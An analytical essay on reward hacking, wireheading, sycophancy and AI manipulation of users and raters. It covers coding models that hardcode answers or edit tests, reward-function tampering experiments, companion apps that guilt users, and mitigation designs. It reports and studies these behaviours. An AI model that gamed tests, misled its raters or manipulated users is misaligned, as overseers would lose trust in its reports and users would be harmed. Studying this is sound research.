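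### Systems that learn from approval

Another argument predicts that AI systems trained on human approval will learn to manipulate the people who approve. Williams and Carroll's paper on chatbots trained for user feedback, from which the 2% result comes, states the general idea. According to Williams and colleagues, a system that training pushes to maximise a reward signal has an incentive to influence the source of that signal "by any means possible". As a set of premises:

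1. People's approval determines the reward that trains the system.
2. The system can win approval in ways other than doing the task well, such as misleading people.
3. In some situations these ways win more approval than honest work does.
4. Training finds these ways and strengthens them.

All of this belongs to the reward source framing. The person who approves can be a paid rater or a user, and she doesn't need to learn anything. Imagine a rater who forgets each answer as soon as she has scored it. She checks programs that a model has written, and approves 90% of those that work. She approves only 10% of replies that admit defeat, but 80% of broken programs whose faults are well hidden. If the model can solve 40% of the problems, the two policies earn

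$$\text{honest: } 0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.42 \qquad \text{misleading: } 0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.84$$

The misleading policy earns twice as much approval from a rater with no memory. A slot machine could not train this rater, because she would not remember any earlier spins.

Slot machines are therefore no evidence for the argument. In the trained learner framing, the person is the one who changes and the system may not learn at all, so the premises about the system's training don't apply. Slot machines show at most that people can be influenced, which nobody disputes.

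The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues built is better evidence, because it learned a way of steering choices that worked on real people. But its designers rewarded it for steering choices, whereas in the argument about approval, influence is supposed to emerge from training for something else.

The chatbot experiments with simulated users are closer evidence for that, and some evidence comes from real people. According to Williams and colleagues, Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that training on human feedback can lead language models to mislead human annotators into giving incorrect feedback on factual and coding questions. As with the forgetful rater, the annotators' standards could stay the same while the model became better at producing wrong answers that met them.

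The argument is strongest if "manipulate" means winning approval that an informed person would not have given. It is much weaker if the word means changing people so that they approve more readily later, because training that scores one answer at a time does little to reward the system for making a rater easier to please.

The word "will" is also too strong. The model may never produce the misleading answer during training, or the rater may catch so many faults that honest answers get more reward. If the rater in the example approved only 5% of broken programs, admitting failure would get more reward than hiding the fault. The premises support the conditional prediction that training will tend to strengthen misleading answers where the model can produce them and people can't easily check them.

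Social media feeds are often cited as a precedent here too. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* sensibly argues that social media can suggest what to measure in conversational AI over time, but that the two needn't have the same effects. A chatbot has more ways of misleading a user because it can write whatever suits her, while a feed can only choose among posts that others have written. But she may also tell the chatbot directly what she wants, which on a feed has to be inferred from her clicks.

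### Rats, addicts and AI that seeks its own reward

In the last of the three arguments, the human takes the AI's place. Everitt and colleagues move from brain electrodes and drugs to machines. Since people can see how such exploits lead to reward, they write, there is "no principled reason" why an advanced system designed to maximise reward couldn't do so as well. That is a claim about what could happen. People who say that capable AI *will* wirehead need something like this:

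1. Rats and addicts pursue a reward signal at the expense of what it normally tracks.
2. They do so because learning from reward made them seek the signal itself.
3. Training a capable AI with reward will make it seek its own reward signal too.
4. Such an AI will be able to reach the process that produces the signal.

The argument depends on a learner that pursues its own reward. A viewer whom a company has hooked on its app is a weak example, because she went there for funny clips and the company found out what would keep her watching. If an AI took her place, the company's role would go to whoever controls the AI's rewards. The example would then show that an outsider can train an AI by controlling its rewards, which developers already do every day.

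Even the rats are an imperfect example, because somebody else implanted the electrode and the rats pressed the lever only after they had felt the current. They show that a learner will repeat direct stimulation once it has had some, but not that a learner who has never had any will work out that it exists and seek it. A person who had never taken heroin but planned for months to get some, purely for the feeling, would be closer to what the argument predicts. Such people exist, but most people who know about heroin leave it alone.

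Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher (not the Turner of the Twitter study), made much of this in 2022, when he argued that reward is not the optimization target of the systems it trains. His argument concerns *policy gradient* methods, which adjust a model directly towards actions that earned reward. In the simplest of them, the update after each action is

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,R\,\nabla_w \log \pi_w(a \mid s)$$

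where $w$ stands for the model's internal settings, $\pi_w(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\nabla_w$ gives the direction of change that would make this action more likely. The reward $R$, together with the constant $\alpha$, only sets how far to move in that direction. Reward shapes the model, but nothing in the formula requires the model to represent reward or want it.

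Turner's example is a robot that picks up rubbish. Whenever it puts something in the bin, a person presses a button that delivers reward. Each press strengthens whatever led to the binning, such as spotting a crisp packet and reaching for it. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand the button. On Turner's account, the robot still has no reason to seize the button, because it has come to care about binning rubbish. It can also foresee that pressing the button repeatedly would make it care about the button instead and stop picking up rubbish. He thinks most people avoid hard drugs for a similar reason. A father who loves his children can predict that heroin would feel wonderful but would also make him stop looking after them.

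Turner uses evolution to answer the objection that training selects for high reward and so should produce systems that want reward. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but produced people who use contraception. Selection for one thing also favours whatever occurs with it. If the robot earned reward only by binning rubbish, training selected for binning rubbish as strongly as for reward.

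### Replies to Turner

Some of his critics accept that his argument holds for policy gradient methods but deny that it covers the systems people worry about. An agent that plans by predicting how much reward each option will bring and picking the one with the most seeks reward by construction. Everitt and colleagues use "RL agent" for any agent that optimises a cumulative reward signal, so their premise that the system seeks reward is true by definition. Whether a given training method produces such an agent is a separate question.

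One critic with a background in the neuroscience of dopamine goes further, arguing that people do optimise for reward, but badly. On this view, people refuse to enter a machine that would give them perfect experiences for life because the thought of their grieving families makes them predict very little reward. A better planner would add up the predicted rewards more accurately and might get in. This could be right, but it is hard to test, because almost any choice counts as seeking reward if we can assume the person predicted the reward badly. Another participant replied that very clever people often stay committed to what they love even when it reduces their own pleasure.

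Others think the dispute is partly about wording. A training algorithm can have reward as its target while the model it produces has some other target, or none. "The agent maximises reward" could describe either the algorithm or the model.

*Two notions of a goal*, which discusses Turner's argument, notes that people keep learning while they act, but a model whose training has stopped only acts. In Redish's account of addiction, each dose raises the value of the next, so addiction depends on continued learning. A model with fixed settings can't get hooked in this way, however much reward someone sends it. If it wireheads after release, it must already have been seeking reward, or something that leads it to the reward process, when training ended. The comparison with addicts fits better during training, or for a system that learns throughout its use.

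Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, when he argued that it was unlikely to take hold because a model early in training would have no concept of reward. But before anyone starts to reward a language model, it has been trained on a lot of text about reward, including stories of AIs that crave it. The model may therefore already have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't produce reward-seeking by itself.

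### Models that tamper with their scoring

In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside testers repeatedly caught coding models scoring well without doing the work. Some models wrote the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. Others changed the tests or the code that scored or timed their programs. People commonly call this reward hacking, and several of Turner's critics take it as proof that reward is the target after all.

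Writing in the expected answers is gaming, because the model exploits what the unchanged tests fail to check. Changing the tests is tampering by Everitt and colleagues' definition, because the designer was relying on the model to leave them alone. So these models do tamper with the process that scores them, at least sometimes, but this doesn't show that they want reward. Training may have taught a model to get tests to pass by rewarding it thousands of times when they did. Such a model might edit a test just to make it pass, without wanting reward, as the robot does when it reaches for a crisp packet.

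Models also cut corners when working for ordinary users, when they are not being trained and can earn no reward. A learned habit of satisfying checks explains this somewhat better than a desire for reward does, although a model that wanted reward and believed it was being trained might behave the same way.

A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether the model wants reward. "To get a higher reward, I should do this" could express a wish for reward, but it could also be a loose way of saying "to do well" or an imitation of how AIs talk in the model's training data.

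Anthropic tested the most direct form of tampering in 2024. Its researchers trained models on a series of tasks that could be gamed in increasingly serious ways, then put them in a setting where they could rewrite their own reward function. The models did so in fewer than one in 500 of roughly 33,000 trials. Turner counts this as support for his view, and it is not what we would expect of a system that pursues reward. But training had never rewarded that act, so a low rate was likely on most views. Those who worry about wireheading can also reply that the models did tamper with their reward in some trials.

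A clearer test would make the model choose between getting the reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting the reward. Most coding cases don't offer this choice, because a model that edits the tests also appears to have finished the job. Turner has said he would change his mind if a model that had gone through ordinary training took the reward more than 70% of the time, across many kinds of task, and also tried to influence the reward signal itself.

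The argument about approval doesn't depend on how such a test comes out. A chatbot can learn to flatter because flattery earned reward, and keep flattering without caring about approval or reward. The difference would show up in situations unlike its training. A chatbot that flattered only from habit should flatter anyone it talks to, including someone whose opinion has no effect on its score. One that sought reward should stop flattering that person once it understood how the scoring worked, and turn its attention to the person or system that set the score.

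## Which framing the arguments about harm to people need

Arguments about harm to people begin with a change in the person, but they differ in what else has to be true of the product. For example, a woman who opens an app forty times a day and wishes she didn't has a complaint against its makers whether or not their system seeks reward or has ever learned anything.

### Compulsive use

The most familiar argument of this kind holds that engagement products and AI companions (chatbots that play a friend or a partner) create compulsive use:

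1. The product controls rewards that a person gets for using it.
2. Those rewards train her to use it more.
3. She ends up using it more than she herself would choose.
4. Trained use that goes against a person's own standards is compulsive and harms her.

This is the trained learner framing with a standard of harm added. Without that standard, the argument would also count against a language course whose students practise every day and are glad they do. Nothing in the list requires the product to learn, so a slot machine with fixed odds could satisfy all of it.

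The best evidence that people form such habits and regret them comes from *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021). It defines addiction as habit formation, where using something today raises demand for it tomorrow, combined with self-control problems, where people use more than they would have chosen in advance. In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads, and the participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

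To look for habits, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use. The payments lasted three weeks, and the recording went on for another six:

| Period | Daily use compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Three weeks with payments | 56 minutes less |
| Next three weeks | 19 minutes less |
| Three weeks after that | 12 minutes less |

If past use had no effect on later use, the difference should have vanished when the payments ended. The effect shrank by a little over a third between the last two periods. If it kept shrinking at that rate, the later reductions would add up to 19 + 12 + 7.6 + …, or about 52 minutes, nearly as much as the original cut. By this estimate, habit would eventually almost double the direct effect of anything that permanently changed people's use.

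Participants predicted these lasting effects quite accurately. But when the researchers told them three weeks ahead that payments were coming, they hardly cut down in preparation. Their response was only 12% of what the researchers' model predicts for people who take their habits into account. They seem to have known that they form habits but hardly acted on that knowledge.

To look for self-control problems, the researchers let a random group set daily time limits for each app, most of which they couldn't override on the spot. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, yet 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept using them until the end of the study. Their use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, and people would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. This is good evidence of harm by people's own standards, because the participants decided how much was too much.

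Allcott and colleagues then use both results in a model to estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of daily use, or 48 minutes. The rough calculation above gives a similar figure of about 42 minutes, which is nearly double 22.

Participants' excess use varied widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (2026), the three economists' policy brief on the same trial, puts it at under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. A product that people overuse can still benefit them on balance. The brief values the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year across American users, but cites estimates that individual platforms each bring Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of benefit. Participants who cut down found it easier to concentrate, while any changes in happiness, anxiety and depression were too small to distinguish from chance.

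The trial doesn't show that the apps' rewards built the habit. The researchers changed how much people used the apps, not the apps themselves. Someone who scrolled less for three weeks might have taken up running, or her friends might have stopped expecting quick replies, and either could keep her use down. Studies of likes help a little, since they connect posting to rewards, but Turner and colleagues found that the most frequent posters were also the most habitual. The trial also included only adult volunteers and took place before short videos became so widespread.

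A closer test would randomly vary one feature, such as autoplay, and ask users whether they would pay to remove it. The test could use the brief's suggested standard, under which a feature is addictive if people choosing in advance would rather not have it, and merely engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more.

### Companion chatbots

For AI companions the evidence is thinner, and some of it fits the argument poorly. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to chat with Replika, a popular companion, or play word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which summarises the results, reports 183 participants. Chatting had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships with others. Four weeks after the study ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming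 than the chatbot.

This counts against the idea that companions hook whoever tries them. It is weaker evidence about people who seek one out because they are lonely. Even in this trial, participants who wanted to connect socially treated the chatbot as more human, and those who treated it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with other people.

Users who chose a companion for themselves give mixed reports. One person in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) calls the chatbot "an unhealthy coping mechanism for loneliness" and describes talking to it for hours. Another says relying on it gets in the way of seeking help from friends, family or professionals. Others credit it with easing their loneliness or depression. The complaints are the kind of evidence the argument needs, because these people judge their use by their own standards. But a handful of quotations can't show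 how common the problem is.

Users whom earlier research called "satisfied dependents" are harder to classify. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), they report less loneliness than others but score higher on problematic use. If they really are satisfied, they may depend on the chatbot without using it more than they would choose to. Their dependence could still hurt them later, since some Replika users describe intense loss after the company changed how their companion behaved.

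Researchers can't easily tell from surveys whether companions make people lonely or loneliness leads people to use them. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) cites research that links intensive use and frequent self-disclosure to lower wellbeing, particularly among people with little support offline. Causation could run both ways. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes a study in which people turned to companions out of loneliness, and continued use could cut them off further from other people.

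The trained learner framing offers one account of how that circle might start. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) suggests that warm, non-judgemental replies encourage users to disclose more, which deepens the relationship and their reliance on it. In this account, the warm reply is the reward that trains users to disclose. Even a chatbot with a fixed script could supply that reward. In *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment*, Adorno, Moharir and Kandala simulate a system that does learn. Trained on engagement, it learned to give immediate comfort without improving the underlying loneliness. But the simulation uses no human data, and its designers built in the assumption that repeated comfort causes harm.

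Some tactics keep people in an app without training them. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises an audit of six large companion apps, which found that five used emotional pressure when a user said goodbye. They appealed to guilt, hinted at what the user would miss, or had the character act as if it were physically holding on to her. These tactics increased engagement. The audit is good evidence of manipulation, but it doesn't show that the apps trained their users, because guilt can keep someone talking for another ten minutes on her first evening, before she has formed any habit.

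### What courts and regulators blamed

Recent legal cases over addictive design mostly rely on the trained learner framing. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman identified in court filings as K.G.M. She described an emotional "rush" from likes and notifications, according to *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* (CBS News). Her lawyers said the companies had designed endless feeds, autoplay and notifications to "hook" young users, according to *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* (Hindustan Times). All of these features could work without a recommender that learns.

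The judge told jurors to ignore the content of the posts and videos K.G.M. saw, because American law shields companies from liability for what others post. This oddly separated the content from the design of the feed. A funny video is a large part of what rewards a viewer, and the endless feed only determines when she gets the next one.

YouTube made a relevant defence when it said that K.G.M. had averaged one minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of short videos. If so, that feed had little chance to train her, though the figure doesn't cover the rest of YouTube. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life, but her lawyers had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in the harm. Both companies said they would appeal. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that a judge let the verdict stand in June.

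A larger case ended without a verdict. Twenty-nine American states had sued Meta, alleging that it designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and hid the risks. Meta denied this, and in August it agreed to pay up to $17 billion, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). An internal document from the trial showed that 1.8% of teenagers used Instagram's "Take a Break" feature, as the National Law Review noted in *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026). How a company offers a limit probably matters a great deal, so the low figure doesn't necessarily mean that teenagers don't want limits. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, most adults set limits when surveys walked them through it.

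The European Commission has accused TikTok under both framings, nine months apart. Its February announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), says the app keeps "rewarding" users with new content until their brains shift into "autopilot mode". The Commission wanted TikTok to consider evidence such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. In July it made a similar preliminary finding against Instagram and Facebook.

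In November the EU turned to the algorithm that picks the videos. A senior official contrasted the new charge with February's findings, according to the AFP report that Khaleej Times published as *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026). The charge is that the more a user engages with one kind of video, such as clips about sadness or body image, the more of it the feed supplies. Qazinform's *TikTok accused of trapping users in harmful content loops* (2026) explains that pressing "not interested" may not help, because the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of what users say they want. This is the reward source framing in its loose sense. The harm comes from what the feed shows, and it could reach even someone who opens TikTok only once a week.

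Both sets of findings are still preliminary. TikTok called February's "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*) and November's "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, 2026, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*). But a defence against one charge may not work against the other. Even if TikTok proved that its algorithm had never learned to hook anyone, endless scrolling could still have trained people to keep opening the app. And proof that the algorithm ranks videos by viewing time wouldn't show that anybody watches compulsively.

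### When AI changes what people want

Another argument predicts that AI will change what people want, so that their choices will stop showing what is in their interests. Spelled out:

1. We find out what is good for people largely by looking at what they choose.
2. AI will cause lasting changes in what people want.
3. Something other than people's interests, such as sales, will drive those changes.
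4. Choices based on the new wants will then be poor evidence of people's interests.

The change has to happen in the person and last. Rewards or persuasion could cause it. A chatbot that spends a year convincing a man that his friends are holding him back may lead him to want different company, even if he enjoys none of the conversations. The trained learner framing therefore covers only changes caused by rewards, and the product doesn't need to learn for any of these changes to happen.

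A one-off deception doesn't support this argument, even though it can lead to a terrible choice. In the standard model of decisions, a person picks the action $a$ with the highest expected value,

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

where $p(s)$ is how likely she thinks it is that the world is in state $s$, and $u(a,s)$ is how much she would value the result. A lie changes $p$. The argument is about changes in $u$.

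Suppose a woman values a train journey at 10 if the train runs and 0 if it doesn't, and a flight at 6. She thinks the train is 95% likely to run, so it is worth 9.5 to her and she chooses it. Then a travel chatbot that earns commission on flights tells her the train is cancelled. She now thinks the train is only 5% likely to run, so its value to her falls to 0.5 and she books the flight. Her booking doesn't show that she prefers flying. A look at the departures board is enough to correct her choice, and next month she takes the train as usual.

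Now suppose the chatbot has instead spent months persuading her that trains are for people who haven't done well in life. She now values the train journey at 4, so she flies even when she knows the train is on time. This suggests a test, which is to tell people the truth and see whether their choices go back to what they were.

The line isn't perfectly sharp, since thirty false stories about her neighbours might leave her disliking them even after the stories are corrected. But in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot that lied about a booking changed what simulated users believed about one ticket without changing what they wanted.

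The trial by Allcott and colleagues offers some evidence of lasting change, because people who had been paid to cut down were still using the apps less weeks later. But the effect was fading, and a change in how long people spend on Facebook needn't be a change in what they want. The trial better supports another reason to think that choices can be poor evidence of interests, one that doesn't require wants to change. People who pay for limits on their own phones already use the apps in ways that don't match their wishes, and the researchers estimate that nearly a third of use is like this.

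The same method could miss the problem that this argument predicts. It detects overuse by comparing what people do with what they would choose in advance. The more an app changed those choices to match actual use, the less addictive it would look. About 42% of the participants did not want to change how long they spent on their phones. Most of them are probably content, but a person whose wants had shifted to fit the app would give the same answer.

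To find such people, researchers would have to record what users want before they start using a product and later compare them with people who never used it. The chatbot studies in which flattery left people with more extreme views are a start. But the shift would also have to last after people stopped using the chatbot and affect what they want as well as what they think.

Even a lasting change isn't enough to show harm. Someone who has learned to enjoy opera also chooses differently from before, and her new choices are a better guide to what is good for her now than her old ones would be. So a critic has to show that the change served something other than the user's interests.

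### Overseers who are rewarded by what they oversee

The last argument concerns people who oversee AI, such as paid raters and engineers who review a model's code. Users count as well when a company trains on their thumbs-up, as OpenAI did for the flattering GPT-4o update. The argument says that AI will condition these people:

1. An overseer's judgement supplies the reward that trains an AI system.
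2. The system's outputs reward the overseer, for example with praise or by saving her work.
3. These rewards make her more lenient, or make her check less.
4. Her new judgement then rewards outputs that she would once have rejected.

This argument needs both framings. A lonely man may form a strong habit of talking to a companion chatbot, but his habit doesn't affect how the chatbot behaves if nobody trains it on his reactions. The forgetful rater supplied the reward, but nothing could condition her. People who cite slot machines in support of this argument leave out the overseer's effect on the AI, while those who cite models that fool their raters leave out the AI's effect on the overseer.

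Besides flattering its overseer, a system could condition her by being nearly always right, because her checks would then rarely find a fault. Suppose an engineer enjoys catching faults and feels that a check that finds nothing is wasted time. Under the learning rule, the value she places on checking moves towards the share of checks that find a fault. That value is 0.5 when half the programs have faults but only 0.02 when one in fifty does, at which point she may stop checking.

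This can reverse what training teaches the system. Say she catches every fault in the programs she checks and approves every program she doesn't check. When the system can't solve a problem, it can either admit this, which she approves 20% of the time, or submit a broken program:

| Share of programs she checks | Approval for admitting failure | Approval for a broken program | What training favours |
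|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 10% | Admitting failure |
| 80% | 20% | 20% | Neither |
| 50% | 20% | 50% | Submitting the broken program |

She relaxed because the system was reliable, and broken programs began to earn more approval than honest admissions. Nobody intended this, and the system never learned to make her careless. In a more alarming version of the argument, training will teach systems to make their overseers careless *because* this earns reward later. That version faces the problem of credit again, since scoring one answer at a time does little to reward a system for approval that comes months later.

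### A changed rating or a changed rater

Approval can rise because the outputs are different or because the overseer is. Let $R(x;\Theta)$ be the approval that outputs $x$ get from a rater with standards $\Theta$. If both change between January and June, the rise in approval splits into two parts:

$$R(x_2;\Theta_2) - R(x_1;\Theta_1) = \underbrace{R(x_2;\Theta_1) - R(x_1;\Theta_1)}_{\text{changed outputs}} + \underbrace{R(x_2;\Theta_2) - R(x_2;\Theta_1)}_{\text{changed rater}}$$

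Suppose our engineer approved 60% of the system's programs in January and approves 80% in June. We can't ask the January engineer to judge the June programs, but a colleague with the same training who has never worked with the system is a reasonable substitute. If the colleague approves 70% of the June programs, about half of the rise comes from a change in the programs and half from a change in the engineer. The programs may have changed because the system got better at coding or because it got better at hiding faults. Only the change in the engineer supports the argument about conditioning.

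Most of what researchers know about faulty feedback concerns ratings that go wrong without any change in the rater. Williams and colleagues write that people might reward bad behaviour because they like validation, judge by short-term results, can't see everything the chatbot did, or want to teach it something harmful. All four could be true of someone whose standards never change. The paper also mentions that people's emotions, beliefs and preferences are malleable. The closest its simulated users come to such a change is a good mood that follows a pleasant experience and lasts for the rest of the conversation, whereas a rater whose standards had changed would still be more lenient the next day.

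Experiments on flattery come closer, because they measure effects on real people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), sycophantic responses left people more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to make amends. Participants also rated these responses as better, trusted the AI more and said they were likelier to use it again. The effects are easiest to interpret one at a time:

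| Measure | Effect of sycophancy (regression coefficient) | What it could show about an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.38 | A changed rating |
| Being in the right | +1.08 | A changed opinion about one matter |
| Willingness to make amends | −0.53 | A changed intention about one matter |
| Trust in the AI's performance | +0.29 | Possibly less checking later |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.51 | Possibly more reliance later |

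The same flattery that earned better ratings also made people want to come back, and the two processes would have to connect in this way. The gap is in the last two rows. Trust and intention to return are self-reported, and a person can trust a chatbot more and still rate its next answer strictly. To show that the flattery changed how people rate, the researchers would need a re-rating test like the one for thumbs-up, preferably with answers on an unrelated topic.

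Sycophancy also did more to convince people they were in the right if they already viewed AI favourably. This was the only such difference that held up after the researchers corrected for running many tests. The difference could matter for oversight if people who work with AI all day tend to think well of it.

Professional raters differ from these participants in ways that could make them either less or more easily swayed. They usually judge answers to other people's questions, so any praise in the answer is aimed at someone else. They also follow written guidelines, and employers can test them with answers that have known faults. But they judge far more answers than an ordinary user, often under time pressure, and a smooth, confident answer rewards them by letting them move on to the next one. We can't tell from results on users which of these differences matters more.

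A study of professionals would need to randomly assign them, for months, to outputs that differ in how pleasant or easy they are to approve. It would have to plant faults that stay equally hard to find, and measure how long the professionals spend checking as well as the scores they give. It should also test them again after a few weeks on other work. If they became as strict as before, a company could deal with the problem by rotating its raters. If they didn't, they would judge the next model leniently too.

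## Which remedies work on which process

Rotating raters would deal with those who had grown lenient, but a model that hides its faults well would fool the new raters too. Retraining the model to admit its faults wouldn't help a rater who has stopped checking. One way to test whether two processes are separate is therefore to see whether a remedy can stop one while the other continues. Engineers can change what a system gains by influencing people, and companies or users themselves can change which rewards reach a person and when.

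### Judging the future by today's reward function

An ordinary agent adds up all the reward it expects to receive, including any it would get after altering its reward function. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that instead scores every imagined future with the settings it has at the moment of choosing, $k$:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\,\Theta_t) \quad\text{becomes}\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\,\Theta_k)$$

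In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the agent no longer gains anything by flipping a setting, because it doesn't use the flipped setting to score its plan. But the settings wrongly reward rocks at first, so it also matters whether the agent lets the user correct them. If it considers that a corrected agent would stop gathering rocks, it avoids the user. If it plans as though its current settings will guide all its later choices, it has no reason to avoid her, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

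Another approach lets the agent learn the reward function from people in a way that its own actions can't bias. It can treat the intended settings as a fixed fact and the user's corrections as evidence about them. Or it can work out which reward function people would have given it if it had followed some harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there, and maximise that function. Everitt and colleagues point out that the first version depends heavily on the designer's assumptions about how corrections relate to intentions. Either version might also make an agent pursue information so strongly that it forcefully interrogates the user.

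These designs protect the reward function but not its input. An agent could still stick pictures of diamonds on its camera, for example. Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the grid instead of the camera's images, because an agent that put up the pictures itself can still keep track of where the real diamonds are. The reward function must read those beliefs correctly, though, or the agent can exploit its misreadings.

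### Why recommenders are harder

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most of these designs don't carry over to recommenders. Both kinds of unbiased learning, and the agent that anticipates its own correction, assume that the intended settings don't affect what happens next. That is plausible on the grid, where a diamond slides the same way whether or not the user wants it. On a feed, the settings correspond to the viewer's tastes, which affect what she clicks. A designer could remove that link only by leaving her clicks out of the recommender's record, but then the recommender couldn't learn which recommendations work.

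The agent that plans as though today's settings will last doesn't need this assumption. The equivalent for a feed is to use the clicks predicted by the frozen model of the viewer as the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that the model would go out of date. If the viewer became interested in politics for her own reasons, the recommender would keep showing her very little of it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a 2026 paper, raises a similar objection to personalised assistants that aim at the preferences they currently infer. Engineers could update the model from recent clicks, but those clicks partly reflect what the recommender chose to show her, so its influence would again affect the reward.

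### Giving no credit for effects through the person

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, allow tastes to affect clicks but deny the system any credit for changing tastes. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is both hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, as a person's political beliefs might be. Let $Z$ be the delicate part and $\bar a$ a default action. The agent then chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

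$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,U(a,\;Z_{\bar a})\,\big]$$

where $U$ is total reward and $Z_{\bar a}$ is how the delicate part would have turned out under the default.

In their toy example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can barge him into the river. An ordinary agent does so. The path-specific agent calculates as if he were still standing there, so barging gains nothing and it goes the long way round. If he falls in by accident, it takes the short path, since it can respond to a change that it had no reason to cause. (It has no reason to pull him out either.)

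The same method works on the two-day app, where showing the hedge clip first loses a tenth of a click but makes the viewer more likely to return. If engineers treat $V$, the value she places on opening the app, as delicate and hold it at 0.4, the clips score as they would for a viewer who never learns, and the kettle clip scores best.

Farquhar and colleagues tried their method on the toy news recommender built by Krueger and colleagues, in which readers grow more interested in whatever they see. They scored the competing recommenders as if readers' interests had not responded to them. Interests then drifted more slowly, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. Some drift remained, and there was some even when a recommender picked articles at random. An accurate recommender speeds up the drift by showing readers the same topics repeatedly, whether or not the change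 in interests raises its score.

Removing the incentive therefore protects people only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that ordinary behaviour seldom harms it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many sides. They add that this would fail if the posts that most interest someone with her present views were also the ones that radicalise her. Experiments alone can't reveal these path-specific effects beyond a single step, so engineers need a simulated user or stronger assumptions.

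### Penalising the change itself

A penalty on changes in taste can discourage side effects as well as deliberate influence. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, first train a model on logs of what users saw and chose. They use it to simulate how tastes would change under a new recommender before anyone deploys it. They then score each item a user picks in three ways and add up the results:

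$$\hat r(u_t) + \hat r(u_0) + \hat r(u_t^{\text{random}})$$

Here $u_t$ is the user's tastes at time $t$, $u_0$ is the tastes she started with, and $u_t^{\text{random}}$ is the tastes she would have had at time $t$ if the recommender had picked at random. Carroll and colleagues call the changes under random recommendations "natural" and use them to approximate how her tastes would change without a recommender.

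The researchers tested the method on simulated users. The table gives the average total per session when the researchers had full access to how those users' tastes changed.

| Tastes used to judge the items | Short horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

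Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender earned the most engagement, but it served items that users would have found worthless by their starting tastes. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that loss slight, though Kuaishou's engineers treat a gain of around 0.1% as important. The improvement in the lower two rows is also less surprising than it looks, because training rewarded the recommender for those same scores. As in the other simulations, the researchers designed the simulated users so that changing their tastes would increase engagement.

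A penalty can prevent a side effect that a path-specific objective misses. In the version of the two-day example where the hedge clip also earns more clicks on day one, the hedge clip scores highest even with $V$ held fixed. Suppose the company instead counts the real effect on return visits but deducts 1.2 clicks for each unit of change in $V$. The hedge clip raises $V$ by 0.3, so its total falls from 1.58 to 1.22, just below the kettle clip's 1.26. But the same deduction would also penalize a teacher who opens a dry course with an entertaining lesson.

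### Shortening the horizon

Engineers could also reward the recommender only for the next click. It then has no incentive to give up a click today to make the viewer return tomorrow, as long as the rest of training doesn't credit it for later visits. This doesn't help when the clip that would bring her back tomorrow is also the one she is most likely to click today, because the feed then trains her as a side effect of seeking that click.

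In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain why researchers have given conflicting advice about optimization horizons. A shorter horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, and it leaves less time for influence to gain more reward than it gives up. But it also leaves out long-term harms, such as the loss of users' trust caused by clickbait.

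They also prove a result for a simple case in which the system can change a person once, permanently. If the changed person would yield more reward per step on average than the unchanged person ever could, the change is always worthwhile over a long enough horizon. A company that lengthens its system's horizon to get rid of clickbait may therefore give the system a reason to seek more lasting changes.

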